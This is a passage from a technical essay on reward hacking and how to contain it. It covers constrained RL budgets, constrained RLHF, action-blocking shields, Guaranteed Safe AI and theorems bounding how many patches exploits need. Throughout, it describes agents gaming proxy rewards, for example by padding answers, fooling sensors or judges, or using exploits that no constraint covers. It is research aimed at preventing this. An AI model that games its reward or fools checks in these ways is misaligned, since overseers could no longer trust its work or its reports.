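For neural networks the gap is small but not zero. Paternain and colleagues bound it by a quantity proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. Their convergence proof assumes that training gets close to the best policy for each setting of the multipliers, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. They tested the method on a grid where the short route to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge, and required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. The agent learned the longer, safe route. But when they forced the policy to act identically across large blocks of cells, the gap grew,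 and with the largest blocks the agent learned no successful policy.

Uncertainty about the environment can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

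The standard training procedure, often called dual ascent, alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d)),

where η is a step size. In the example, start with λ = 0 and η = 1, and let the agent find the best policy in each round. It exploits for seven rounds, and λ climbs by 0.9 each time to 6.3. It then works honestly while λ falls by 0.1 per round. Once λ dips below 6 the agent exploits for one round, λ jumps back up, and nine honest rounds follow. Averaged over many rounds, the agent exploits 10% of the time, as it should. But no single round produces a policy that does so. Developers who stop training and release the latest policy get one that always exploits or one that never does.

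Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a general weakness. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. No fixed weighting of the three rewards makes it learn to do this. They instead give the policy the current multiplier as an input and keep updating the multiplier after training ends. Under Slater's condition and some assumptions about measurement, the agent then meets its requirements in the long run with probability one, and its reward stays close to the optimum. This method requires someone to keep measuring the costs for as long as the agent runs.

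Language-model training usually avoids the tie because its objective penalizes straying from a reference model. Suppose the reference policy in the example chooses the exploit half the time, and the penalty has weight 1 and is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy for a given λ then satisfies p/(1 − p) = e^(6−λ). At λ ≈ 8.2, a single policy exploits in exactly 10% of episodes. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies objectives of this kind with several constraints and proves that, with a modified version of the alternating updates, the final policy converges, not just the average.

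### Limiting violations during training

Multiplier methods don't guarantee that the constraints are satisfied until the methods have converged. Violations before then may not matter in a simulator, but they matter for a robot that learns by moving around a factory.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed a method, CPO, that takes the budgets into account at every update. It estimates from recent experience how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the most reward among those whose estimated cost is within budget and whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most δ. The estimate can be wrong, but only by a limited amount:

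Jᵢ(new policy) ≤ dᵢ + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest expected change in future cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest.

The bound is often loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible overshoot is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below roughly 0.07. The working algorithm also replaces the exact update with approximations that the theorem does not cover. Achiam and colleagues therefore add a safety margin to the cost and a recovery step for when the policy exceeds the cost limit.

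CPO was tested on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe zone. In Gather, it collects green apples and must avoid red bombs. A simple point agent and a four-legged "ant" attempted both tasks, and a humanoid attempted only Circle. CPO kept the cost close to the limit on all five combinations. The multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training but often missed it earlier. In the ant's Circle task, it kept the cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350. The ant then learned to run, and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

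Fixed penalties did worse on that task. With a penalty of 1, the ant pursued reward and incurred enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward, because an ant that is still learning to run strays outside the safe zone by accident, and a heavy penalty teaches it to stay put. This second failure does not occur in the worked example, where the agent already knows the honest option and that option incurs no cost.

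CPO's advantage did not hold in every later test. On Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, CPO often exceeded its budgets, while simpler multiplier methods stayed closer to them.

### Averages and single episodes

Because a budget limits only the average, the agent that exploits 10% of the time satisfies its constraint perfectly, although it has an 88% chance of exploiting at least once in 20 episodes. Stricter requirements change the optimum:

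| Requirement in the worked example | Largest share of episodes with the exploit | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost is at most 0.1 | 10% | 4.6 |
| Each episode has at least a 95% chance of costing at most 0.1 | 5% | 4.3 |
| Every episode costs at most 0.1 | 0% | 4.0 |

Only the last requirement removes the exploit. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) draws the same distinction for a cleaning robot. A hard cap on cost would hold in every episode, but the fixed penalty used in training only encourages low cost.

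The phrase "with high probability" can also refer to the training data rather than to episodes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to the plain budget in language-model training. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces it with a high-confidence guarantee that the finished model meets its constraint, which allows for the chance that the training sample was misleading. A model that meets the constraint may still produce some harmful answers. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which can rule out a policy with an acceptable average cost but a few disastrous episodes.

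Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee "with probability one" applies to the long-run average within a single endless run, so an agent can satisfy it and still exploit the reward infinitely often.

### What happens as constraints accumulate

Patching adds constraints one at a time, and each new constraint can change the effect of the earlier ones. Suppose the agent in the example has a second exploit that earns 8. The designers have noticed only the first exploit, and their penalty of 3 lowers its score to 7. The agent switches to the second exploit, so the patch appears to have worked. The designers then discover the second exploit and penalise it by 5, which lowers its score to 3. The agent returns to the first exploit, which still scores 7, compared with 4 for honest work. The critical penalty for the first exploit was 2 while the second was unpenalised, but rose to 6 once the designers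 penalised the second.

Adaptive multipliers correct this, since the first multiplier rises again when the first exploit exceeds its budget. But separate budgets add up. With ten different exploits, each earning more reward than honest work and each with a budget of 0.1, the optimal policy exploits in every episode and breaks no constraint. A single budget on the total cost would prevent this, provided the designers think to merge the costs.

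New constraints can also shrink the feasible set until it is empty. Suppose a faulty cost signal assigns honest work an average cost of 0.2 per episode, and exploits cost at least as much. No mixture of the two can then meet a limit of 0.1, so dual ascent keeps raising the multiplier at every update. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) demonstrates this with a simulated agent given the impossible constraint of never touching the ground. With ordinary multipliers, the training steps grew until the agent's performance collapsed, so the paper recommends normalising the multipliers.

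Constraints can be hard to satisfy together even when each is easy alone. In the same environment, the agent learned to satisfy each constraint in separate runs of 3 million steps. Doing well on the main task under all of them at once was much harder, even with 10 million steps. The best results came from adding a constraint on task success and using its multiplier to also weight the main reward while the agent was still looking for a feasible policy. Theorems about the duality gap don't cover this search problem, because they assume that the agent finds the best policy for each set of multipliers.

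### Constrained training of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on the scores of a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Safe RLHF instead trains a reward model on labels for helpfulness and a separate cost model on labels for harmfulness. It then trains the language model to maximise reward while keeping the average cost within a set limit. Because the cost is also a learned estimate, the constraint applies only to the cost model's scores, and a harmful answer that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless does not count against the limit.

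Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, constrain the proxy rewards themselves rather than forbidding any behaviour, so that training stops raising a score once a higher score no longer means better text. They tested this by having GPT-2, a small language model, write the next line of an everyday conversation. One proxy measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of several other text-quality measures stood in for the true objective.

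When the model was trained on either proxy alone, the true score rose and then fell. This turning point is called a proxy point. Because the two proxies are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately. The model was then trained to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour while hitting both values in that pair exactly. This beat ordinary training with fixed weights tuned over the same number of runs, and it held up better when training ran three times as long.

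The targets had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the true score level off early, and setting them 10% too high caused over-optimisation to return. Finding the right targets requires some access to the true objective, which designers usually lack. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest occasionally pausing training to consult human raters.

A later test on larger models was less favourable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on proxy reward models of three sizes, with a larger reward model standing in for the true objective. The constrained method held the proxy reward near its threshold, as intended, but the true reward kept changing because many policies share the same proxy score, and fixing that score does not determine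 which of them training produces.

Dai and colleagues propose constraining where the proxy is used, by steering the model away from words that the reward model's training data would not support in that context. The proxy agreed with the true reward in about 76% of comparisons when answers stayed within the supported region and 58% when they left it. With this method, true and proxy reward rose together at all three sizes. The size of the method's advantage is uncertain, because they were comparing their own proposal with its rivals and used a model instead of human judges. The finding that drift can occur while a constraint is satisfied is harder to dismiss, because one clear case is enough to establish it.

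*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct use of a budget against known exploits. Its method starts with a language model that has already learned to exploit its reward, compares the model's answers with those of the version before RLHF, and infers a reward function that would explain the difference. It then breaks that function into thousands of small features and looks for those that contribute unusually strongly to a set of known exploits. For a model that had learned to pad its answers, it found 22 such features, including needless caveats and restatement. The method then splits the reward into a clean part and an exploit part. Its constrained version maximises the clean part while keeping the average exploit part below a ceiling, typically 10 to 20% of its original level.

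| Training method | True reward | Proxy reward minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Penalty for straying from the reference model | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Fixed penalty on the exploit part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Budget on the exploit part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The budget removed about three quarters of the difference between proxy and true reward, and the model still refused about 91% of truly harmful requests. The budget did no better than a well-chosen fixed penalty, so its main advantage is that nobody has to choose the penalty. Most of the improvement over the general-purpose methods seems to come from knowing which features to target. Identifying those features takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, and Beigi and colleagues note that this limits the method's use against exploits nobody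 has anticipated.

### Costs that nobody has written down

The theorems share this limitation because they take the cost functions as given. Zero duality gap requires bounded costs and budgets that leave some slack, and CPO's bound requires cost estimates from recent experience. Neither result requires the costs to cover everything the designers care about, and no assumption about the costs alone could show that they do.

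In the example with two exploits, an agent can stay within budget without ever doing the intended task. Suppose the designers have set a budget of 0.1 for the first exploit and have not yet noticed the second. The optimal policy uses the first exploit in 10% of episodes and the second in the other 90%, for an average proxy reward of 8.2. This policy satisfies the budget, and the duality gap is zero.

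## Shields: blocking actions with a proof

A budget on expected cost limits an average, so an agent can stay within it and still exploit the reward in some episodes. A shield instead checks every action before it takes effect and blocks any that could lead to a breach of a safety specification, even many steps later. Under certain assumptions, researchers can prove that the shield prevents breaches while the agent is still learning, whatever algorithm trains it. The agent still maximises the same proxy reward, but only through the actions the shield allows.

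### Building a shield for a water tank

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to keep the heater's energy use low. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

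The designer writes these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Gφ means that φ holds at every step from now on, and Xφ means that φ holds at the next step. The specification is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds, and the third requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for just as long. All four rules are safety specifications in the technical sense, meaning that a violation happens at a definite moment and can't be undone. "The boat eventually finishes a lap" is not a safety specification, because a boat that hasn't finished yet still might. Adding a deadline, such as 20 steps, would make it one.

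A computer then builds the shield as follows.

1. It translates the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. The automaton reads the water level and the valve setting each second and enters an error state if they break a rule.
2. It takes an abstraction of the environment, which is a second automaton describing how the level can change. The designer has to supply this. The abstraction may include changes that never happen in reality, but it must include all those that can.
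3. It combines the two automata into a game. Each second, an imaginary opponent picks any water level that the abstraction allows, and the controller picks a valve setting. The controller loses if play reaches the error state. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. It finds the winning region, the states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the opponent does. To do so it starts with every state except the error state, removes those from which the opponent can force play out of the set, and repeats until there is nothing left to remove.
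5. In each state, it allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep play inside the winning region.

The resulting shield never lets the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, so opening it at 93 is safe but opening it at 94 could fill the tank. The valve may close only at 4 litres or more, because it must then stay closed while up to 3 litres drain. Both limits come from solving the game rather than from the designer. The solution accounts for later steps, so the shield acts while a safe option still exists.

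Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if a violation could follow in some environment consistent with the abstraction. It therefore does not block an exploit that breaks none of the written rules.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces that action if it is unsafe. The post-posed version also works with an already trained policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

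Many learning algorithms are proven to converge on the best policy in any MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues keep these proofs valid by treating the environment and the shield together as one larger MDP. This requires the agent to observe the shield's internal state, which for the tank includes how recently the valve moved. A post-posed shield must also choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, though the rule may be random, because otherwise the agent's environment would keep changing. Under these conditions, the algorithm converges on the policy with the most proxy reward among those the shield allows.

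With a post-posed shield, designers must decide what reward the agent receives when its choice is blocked. They can penalise the choice or give the agent the reward for the replacement action. In the second case, the agent may learn to keep choosing unsafe actions, since the shield makes them harmless. Neither option guarantees a policy that is safe without the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the tank. The shielded agents broke no rules and performed at least as well as unshielded ones, often learning faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shields they timed took at most two seconds to build, but the problems were small and their rules simple.

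### Shields that tolerate some risk

In many environments every action carries some risk, and a shield that demanded certainty would have nothing to allow. A probabilistic shield calculates, for each action, the lowest achievable probability of a violation within the next k steps. It then allows action a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5 and a safest action that carries a 2% risk, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 4%. The safest action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck. But there is no ceiling on the risk. If the safest action carries a 40% risk, one with an 80% risk passes too.

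Designers can set a fixed limit instead and fall back on the safest action when no action meets it. Small risks still add up. An agent that takes a separate 1% risk at each of 100 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one violation. The shield's risk calculation also assumes the agent will choose the safest action at every later decision, which the shield does not require. The calculation looks only k steps ahead, so the agent can walk into a trap that lies beyond that.

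Computing such a shield in advance means analysing every combination of state and action, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) does the calculation while the agent is running. While a robot travels down a corridor, for example, the computer analyses the choices at the next junction. The analysis requires a model of how everyone else in the environment behaves, which designers can write from knowledge of the setting or learn from observation.

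In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a two-player version of Snake. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in all 200 calculations at each setting. An earlier shield for a similar problem, computed in advance, took about six hours to look 10 steps ahead. But the online calculation has no guaranteed maximum time, so the method suits only agents that can wait. In 100 games after training, a shielded agent won 96 and an unshielded one won 54.

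Könighofer and colleagues also removed the shield after training. An agent trained with it won 698 of 1,000 games, against 870 for an agent trained without one. Penalising the shielded agent for each blocked action during training raised its wins only to 776. With a shield in place during play, the first two agents won 906 and 913 games. A shield used as a patch therefore has to stay on for as long as the agent runs, because the agent may never have learned to avoid what the shield blocks.

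### Shields for uncertain dynamics

Probabilistic shields need exact transition probabilities, which designers seldom have. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a robust MDP, in which each state and action has a set of possible probability distributions over next states. An imaginary adversary picks one from the set at every step. A policy is safe if, for every adversary,

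P(the run satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − p,

where φ is the LTL specification and p is the risk the designers accept over the whole run.

The shield tracks a violation budget y, which starts at p. For each state, it also stores β, an upper bound on the probability of an eventual violation if the agent acts as safely as possible against a worst-case adversary. When the agent picks an action, or a random mixture of actions, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least its β, and the worst-case average of the new budgets must not exceed y.

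Suppose y = 0.1, and an action leads either to a safe room with β = 0 or to a corridor with β = 0.3. If the probability of reaching the corridor is between 0.1 and 0.2, the worst-case average is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The shield allows the action, and the agent can save the remaining 0.04 for later risks. If the probability could be as high as 0.4, the worst-case average rises to 0.12 and the shield rejects the action. The agent may still take it with probability 5/6 if it takes a riskless action otherwise, since 5/6 × 0.12 = 0.1.

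Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield is sound and, under further conditions, optimal:

- *Sound* means that every policy that complies with the shield is safe, whichever probabilities the adversary picks. The proof requires β at the starting state to be at most p. The agent also never runs out of permitted choices.
- *Optimal* means that for every safe policy, some compliant policy has at least as high an expected return against every adversary. This holds exactly if β is the true worst-case probability.

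If β is too high by at most e, and is below p by a margin m > 0 at the start, the loss of return is at most 2B · e/(e + m), where B is the largest possible total reward in absolute value. With e = 0.001 and m = 0.04, this bound is about 5% of B. If the shield works on a simplified description of the environment, the optimality proof also requires the simplified history to determine the full history. In Pacman, for example, a shield can ignore the coins because a record of the agent's positions determines which coins are left.

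Optimality is measured by the reward the agent trains on. If the safe policy with the highest proxy reward is an exploit, the theorem guarantees that the shield allows some policy that scores just as well. This property helps keep the agent useful, but it also means that a better shield does not discourage exploits outside its specification.

The designers estimate the transition probabilities by trying each action in each state many times in a simulator. From the counts, they calculate an interval for each transition that has at most probability τ of missing the true value. With ψ transitions, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. The resulting guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with, say, 95% confidence that the sample was not misleading, every compliant policy satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − p.

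The intervals can be wide. With 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, τ is 0.00005. A transition that never occurs in 10 trials could still have a probability of up to 65%. This limit falls to about 1% after 1,000 trials and about 0.05% after 20,000. The limit never reaches zero, so the designers must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition.

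The experiments used six environments:

| Environment and rule | Required probability of keeping the rule | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming: use the fast mode at most 50 times | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming: keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Grid world: never touch a bomb | 0.5 | 225 |
| Grid world: after touching a bomb, spend two steps in a row with a medic, starting within 10 steps | 0.99 | 4,950 |
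| Pacman: avoid the ghost | 0.95 | 4,624 |
| Pacman with unreliable controls: avoid the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, set the overall confidence at 95% and averaged results over three training runs. The robust shields met the required probability wherever they could be built. Shields based on a single best estimate of each probability often failed to meet it at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents often earned high rewards. With few samples, the robust shields reduced rewards somewhat, and in Pacman with unreliable controls, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build one. With more samples, rewards approached those obtained with a shield built from the exact probabilities.

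Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. A policy that broke its rule in 10% of episodes would show no violations in 15 episodes about one time in five, so at the stricter thresholds the assurance of safety comes mainly from the proof. The sampling also relies on a simulator in which dangerous actions do no harm.

### Adding specifications one at a time

A patching loop produces rules one by one, and designers may build a separate small shield for each. Run together, these shields can leave the agent with no permitted action, even if each is correct for its own rule. Suppose the designers of the water tank start with a shield against overflow alone. It lets the valve open at 96 litres, because the level will be at most 98 a second later and the valve can then close. They later add a separate shield for the three-second rule. If the level does reach 98, the overflow shield forbids keeping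 the valve open and the other shield forbids closing it.

The remedy is to solve the game again for all the rules at once, as Alshiekh and colleagues do. The joint solution avoids the conflict by never opening the valve above 93 litres. Sometimes no joint solution exists. For example, with the same flow rates but a capacity of 7 litres, any controller can be forced to break one of the four rules, even though each is easy to follow alone. Solving the game reveals this before training begins, whereas contradictory budgets on expected cost may show up only as training that fails to settle.

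Solving the game jointly also avoids a problem with fixed penalties, where suppressing one exploit can make an earlier one attractive again. A joint shield enforces every earlier rule along with the new one, so an exploit stays blocked if its rule is specified correctly. But the computation grows quickly as rules are added. Ten rules whose automata have three states each can produce up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and that number is multiplied by the number of states in the environment's abstraction. A new rule may also concern something the abstraction left out. A limit on water temperature, for example, would require a model of the heater.

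Probabilistic shields allow some risk under each rule, and these risks add up across rules, as separate cost budgets do. Designers who want to limit the overall risk therefore have to set a single threshold for the combined specification.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs guarantee safety only if their assumptions hold. If a behaviour earns more reward because an assumption is false, training will favour that behaviour.

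The abstraction has to cover everything the environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues count any step outside it as a win for the controller, since no one can plan for behaviour the model excludes. After such a step, the shield guarantees nothing. If the tank's pump could deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The hide-and-seek agents that forced ramps through a wall show that an agent can find such gaps by itself. A model that treated walls as solid would have given a shield no grounds for blocking the moves that led up to this. Robust shields relax this requirement by allowing a range of probabilities, but the true probabilities must still fall within that range. The model may omit an exploit that depends on a transition rarer than the assumed minimum probability.

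A shield also depends on correct sensing and labelling, because it checks only labels such as "level above 99". In the Seaquest experiment, the agent's only input was the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A household robot has no simulator to read from. If a camera supplies the labels, an agent can satisfy the specification by fooling the camera instead of avoiding the forbidden behaviour, much as the robot hand fooled its judges by moving in front of the object.

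Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, a shield prevents only the harms its specification covers. A shield proven to keep the racing boat from hitting walls does not prevent displacement, because the boat can still shuttle without hitting anything.

Finally, a safe action must always be available. A shield built from a safety game ensures this as long as the agent starts inside the winning region. A probabilistic shield that looks only k steps ahead does not ensure it, and when every available action is dangerous, the shield allows the least dangerous one, however dangerous that is. If such situations also offer a high proxy reward, the agent has a reason to seek them out.

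### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this kind of proof to AI in general. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within the world model or bounds the probability that it does not. The water tank's shield is a small example of the same idea. Nobody needs to understand how the AI works internally, provided the verifier can check the system or its outputs.

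The proposal's world models range from trained black-box simulators, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to formally verified abstractions of the laws of physics. Its specifications range from hand-written rules for limited properties to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Some of the suggested early applications, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, need only a very simple world model and specification.

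The main objection is that the proof is the easy part, and that safety depends on getting the specification and the world model right. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this for the specification. They note that a measurable stand-in for harm can fail under optimisation like any other proxy, so a specification may have to be very accurate. They require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, which removes any incentive to optimise for it further. But if the system also maximises a reward, it can still gain from harmful behaviour that the specification permits.

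The world model has drawn sharper criticism. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one group of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. One of the proposal's authors wrote a defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and a reader asked in the comments how anyone could over-approximate human psychology or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

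Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Martinez Suñe similarly replies to Dickson that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. But with an error probability of 0.1% per step, the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, and keeping it at 99% requires an error probability of about 0.001%. The error probability must also stay that low under the policy the agent actually adopts, and an agent that benefits from errors in the model will encounter them more often than average.

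Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This is plausible, but people could not audit a model buried inside such an AI. They acknowledge that an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to a general AI, and suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. But a set broad enough to be safe may be too broad for any useful proof, which is the same problem robust shields have with small samples.

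Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they can still be false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research areas and describes verified models of an AI's effects on the world as still hard to build.

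The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. One aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme had dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because general-purpose models were likely to acquire the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and verification. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

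The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now starts with cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write than for human welfare. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a precedent. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids.

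Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, so that trust would rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions that people still have to check. Making proofs easier to produce could also improve the rewards used in training. ARIA argues that a proof checker is much harder to exploit than a set of software tests, because a proof must cover every case and a program can pass the tests but fail on cases they don't cover. However, a program that provably meets an incomplete specification would still earn the reward.

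## The case that patching can finish

A shield enforces the rules its designers have written, and each new exploit reveals a rule they missed. People who expect patching to finish think the missing rules eventually run out. Several theorems support this view, and some give an explicit limit on the number of patches. The limits range from a few to more than a quadrillion, depending on what the designers know and how far each patch generalises.

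### Finitely many channels

Suppose there are N channels for raising the proxy reward without serving the true objective. In each round the agent uses an open channel, the designers notice, and their patch closes it. If closed channels stay closed and no patch opens a new one, the number of open channels falls by at least one per round, so none are left after at most N rounds, even if the designers don't know N.

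The boat race meets these conditions with N = 4. Unlike hard blocks, fixed penalties can violate them by reopening a closed channel.

The loop can survive some new channels. If each patch opens m new ones on average, the designers expect to need

N(1 + m + m² + …) = N/(1 − m)

patches, as long as m is below 1. Ten channels then take 20 patches if m = 0.5 and 100 if m = 0.9. If m is above 1, the expected number has no limit. Lenat thought that the rule changes after Eurisko's first victory created more loopholes than they removed, which would put that game above 1.

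A patch may also close a channel only partly. In the rubric-repair loop of *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, 540 exploit cases led to 1,451 new marking criteria, nearly three per case. Repeated repair raised the system's overall accuracy from 0.506 to 0.533. But the honest answer outscored the exploit on only 33% of the 2,796 tasks whose rubrics the loop rewrote, up from 0.1%. The exploits' average lead almost vanished, but on the rest of those tasks an exploit still scored at least as well as the honest answer.

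N can also be too large for the bound to be useful. If each patch bans only the exact strategy that the designers observed, every bad strategy counts as a separate channel. An agent that makes 50 yes-or-no choices has 2⁵⁰ strategies, more than a quadrillion. Even if only one in a million is bad, the designers might need a billion patches.

### Exploits as counterexamples

Designers can do much better if they can learn something from each exploit about behaviours they haven't seen. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs, has exact results on this. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner who proposes a rule and receives either confirmation or a counterexample, a case the rule gets wrong. In patching, the rule sorts behaviours into allowed and forbidden, and an exploit is a counterexample because the rule wrongly allowed it.

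Suppose the designers have a list of 2²⁰ candidate rules, about a million, and know that one of them is right. They can then proceed as follows.

1. Forbid a behaviour if at least half of the remaining candidates forbid it.
2. Train the agent until it finds an exploit.
3. Strike out every candidate that would have allowed the exploit, and return to step 1.

The exploit got through, so more than half of the remaining candidates must have allowed it, and step 3 removes them all. At that rate, 20 patches are enough to reduce 2²⁰ candidates to one. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, calls this the halving algorithm and proves that the number of mistakes it makes is at most log₂ of the number of candidates. The vote is essential because a learner who instead adopts any surviving candidate may eliminate only that one with each mistake (Sutherland and Hu,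 2025, *Online Learning*). The designers could then need 1,048,575 patches, which would take about 2,900 years at one a day.

The bound of 20 assumes that the right rule is on the list and that the designers notice every exploit. They must also never mistake honest work for an exploit, because a single such mistake permanently removes the right rule from the list.

Even then, exploitation can end before the designers have found the right rule. A rule can also err by forbidding honest work, and exploits can't reveal this error because the agent never gets to perform a forbidden behaviour. Designers can detect it by checking that honest work still succeeds. In an extreme case, exactly one of 2²⁰ behaviours is acceptable and the designers don't know which. Each behaviour has the support of only one candidate rule, so the majority vote forbids them all, which prevents exploits but also stops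 the agent from doing anything useful. If somebody then reports the one honest behaviour that the rule has blocked, the designers know the right rule immediately. If they learn only from exploits, they have to permit behaviours one at a time and may again need 1,048,575 patches. Angluin proves this lower bound for several kinds of question, including the one-sided kind that can only reveal something wrongly allowed.

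### Rules built from features

Nobody can keep an explicit list of candidate rules in most realistic settings, as Angluin points out, but some families of rules can be learned without one. Suppose the designers can check for n features, such as "edits a test file" or "reads the answer key", and a behaviour is bad exactly when it has at least one of k bad features. Littlestone's algorithm Winnow gives each feature a starting weight of 1 and forbids any behaviour whose features have a total weight above n/2. When an exploit gets through, the designers double the weights of its features. When the rule blocks honest work, they set the weights of that work's features to zero, since honest work cannot have a bad feature.

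If k of n features are bad, Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes, counting both kinds. With 5 bad features, the limit is 101 mistakes when there are 1,000 features in total and 201 when there are a million. Designers can therefore watch a vast number of features with few extra patches, provided that the bad ones are among them.

Angluin also describes a method that removes constraints instead of adding them. It applies when the right rule is a set of requirements that each involve at most k of n yes-or-no features. The designers begin by imposing every requirement of this form and drop one only when it blocks honest work. The rule in force is never more permissive than the right one, so no exploit gets through. The designers make at most (2n + 1)ᵏ corrections, or 1,681 for 20 features and k = 2. But the initial requirements contradict one another, so the agent can do nothing at first,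 and people have to supply the examples of honest work.

### The Littlestone dimension

The Littlestone dimension of a set of candidate rules is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can be sure of forcing in a repeated game. In each round, the opponent names a behaviour, the designers say whether it is acceptable, and the opponent tells them they are wrong. At least one candidate rule must always fit all the opponent's corrections.

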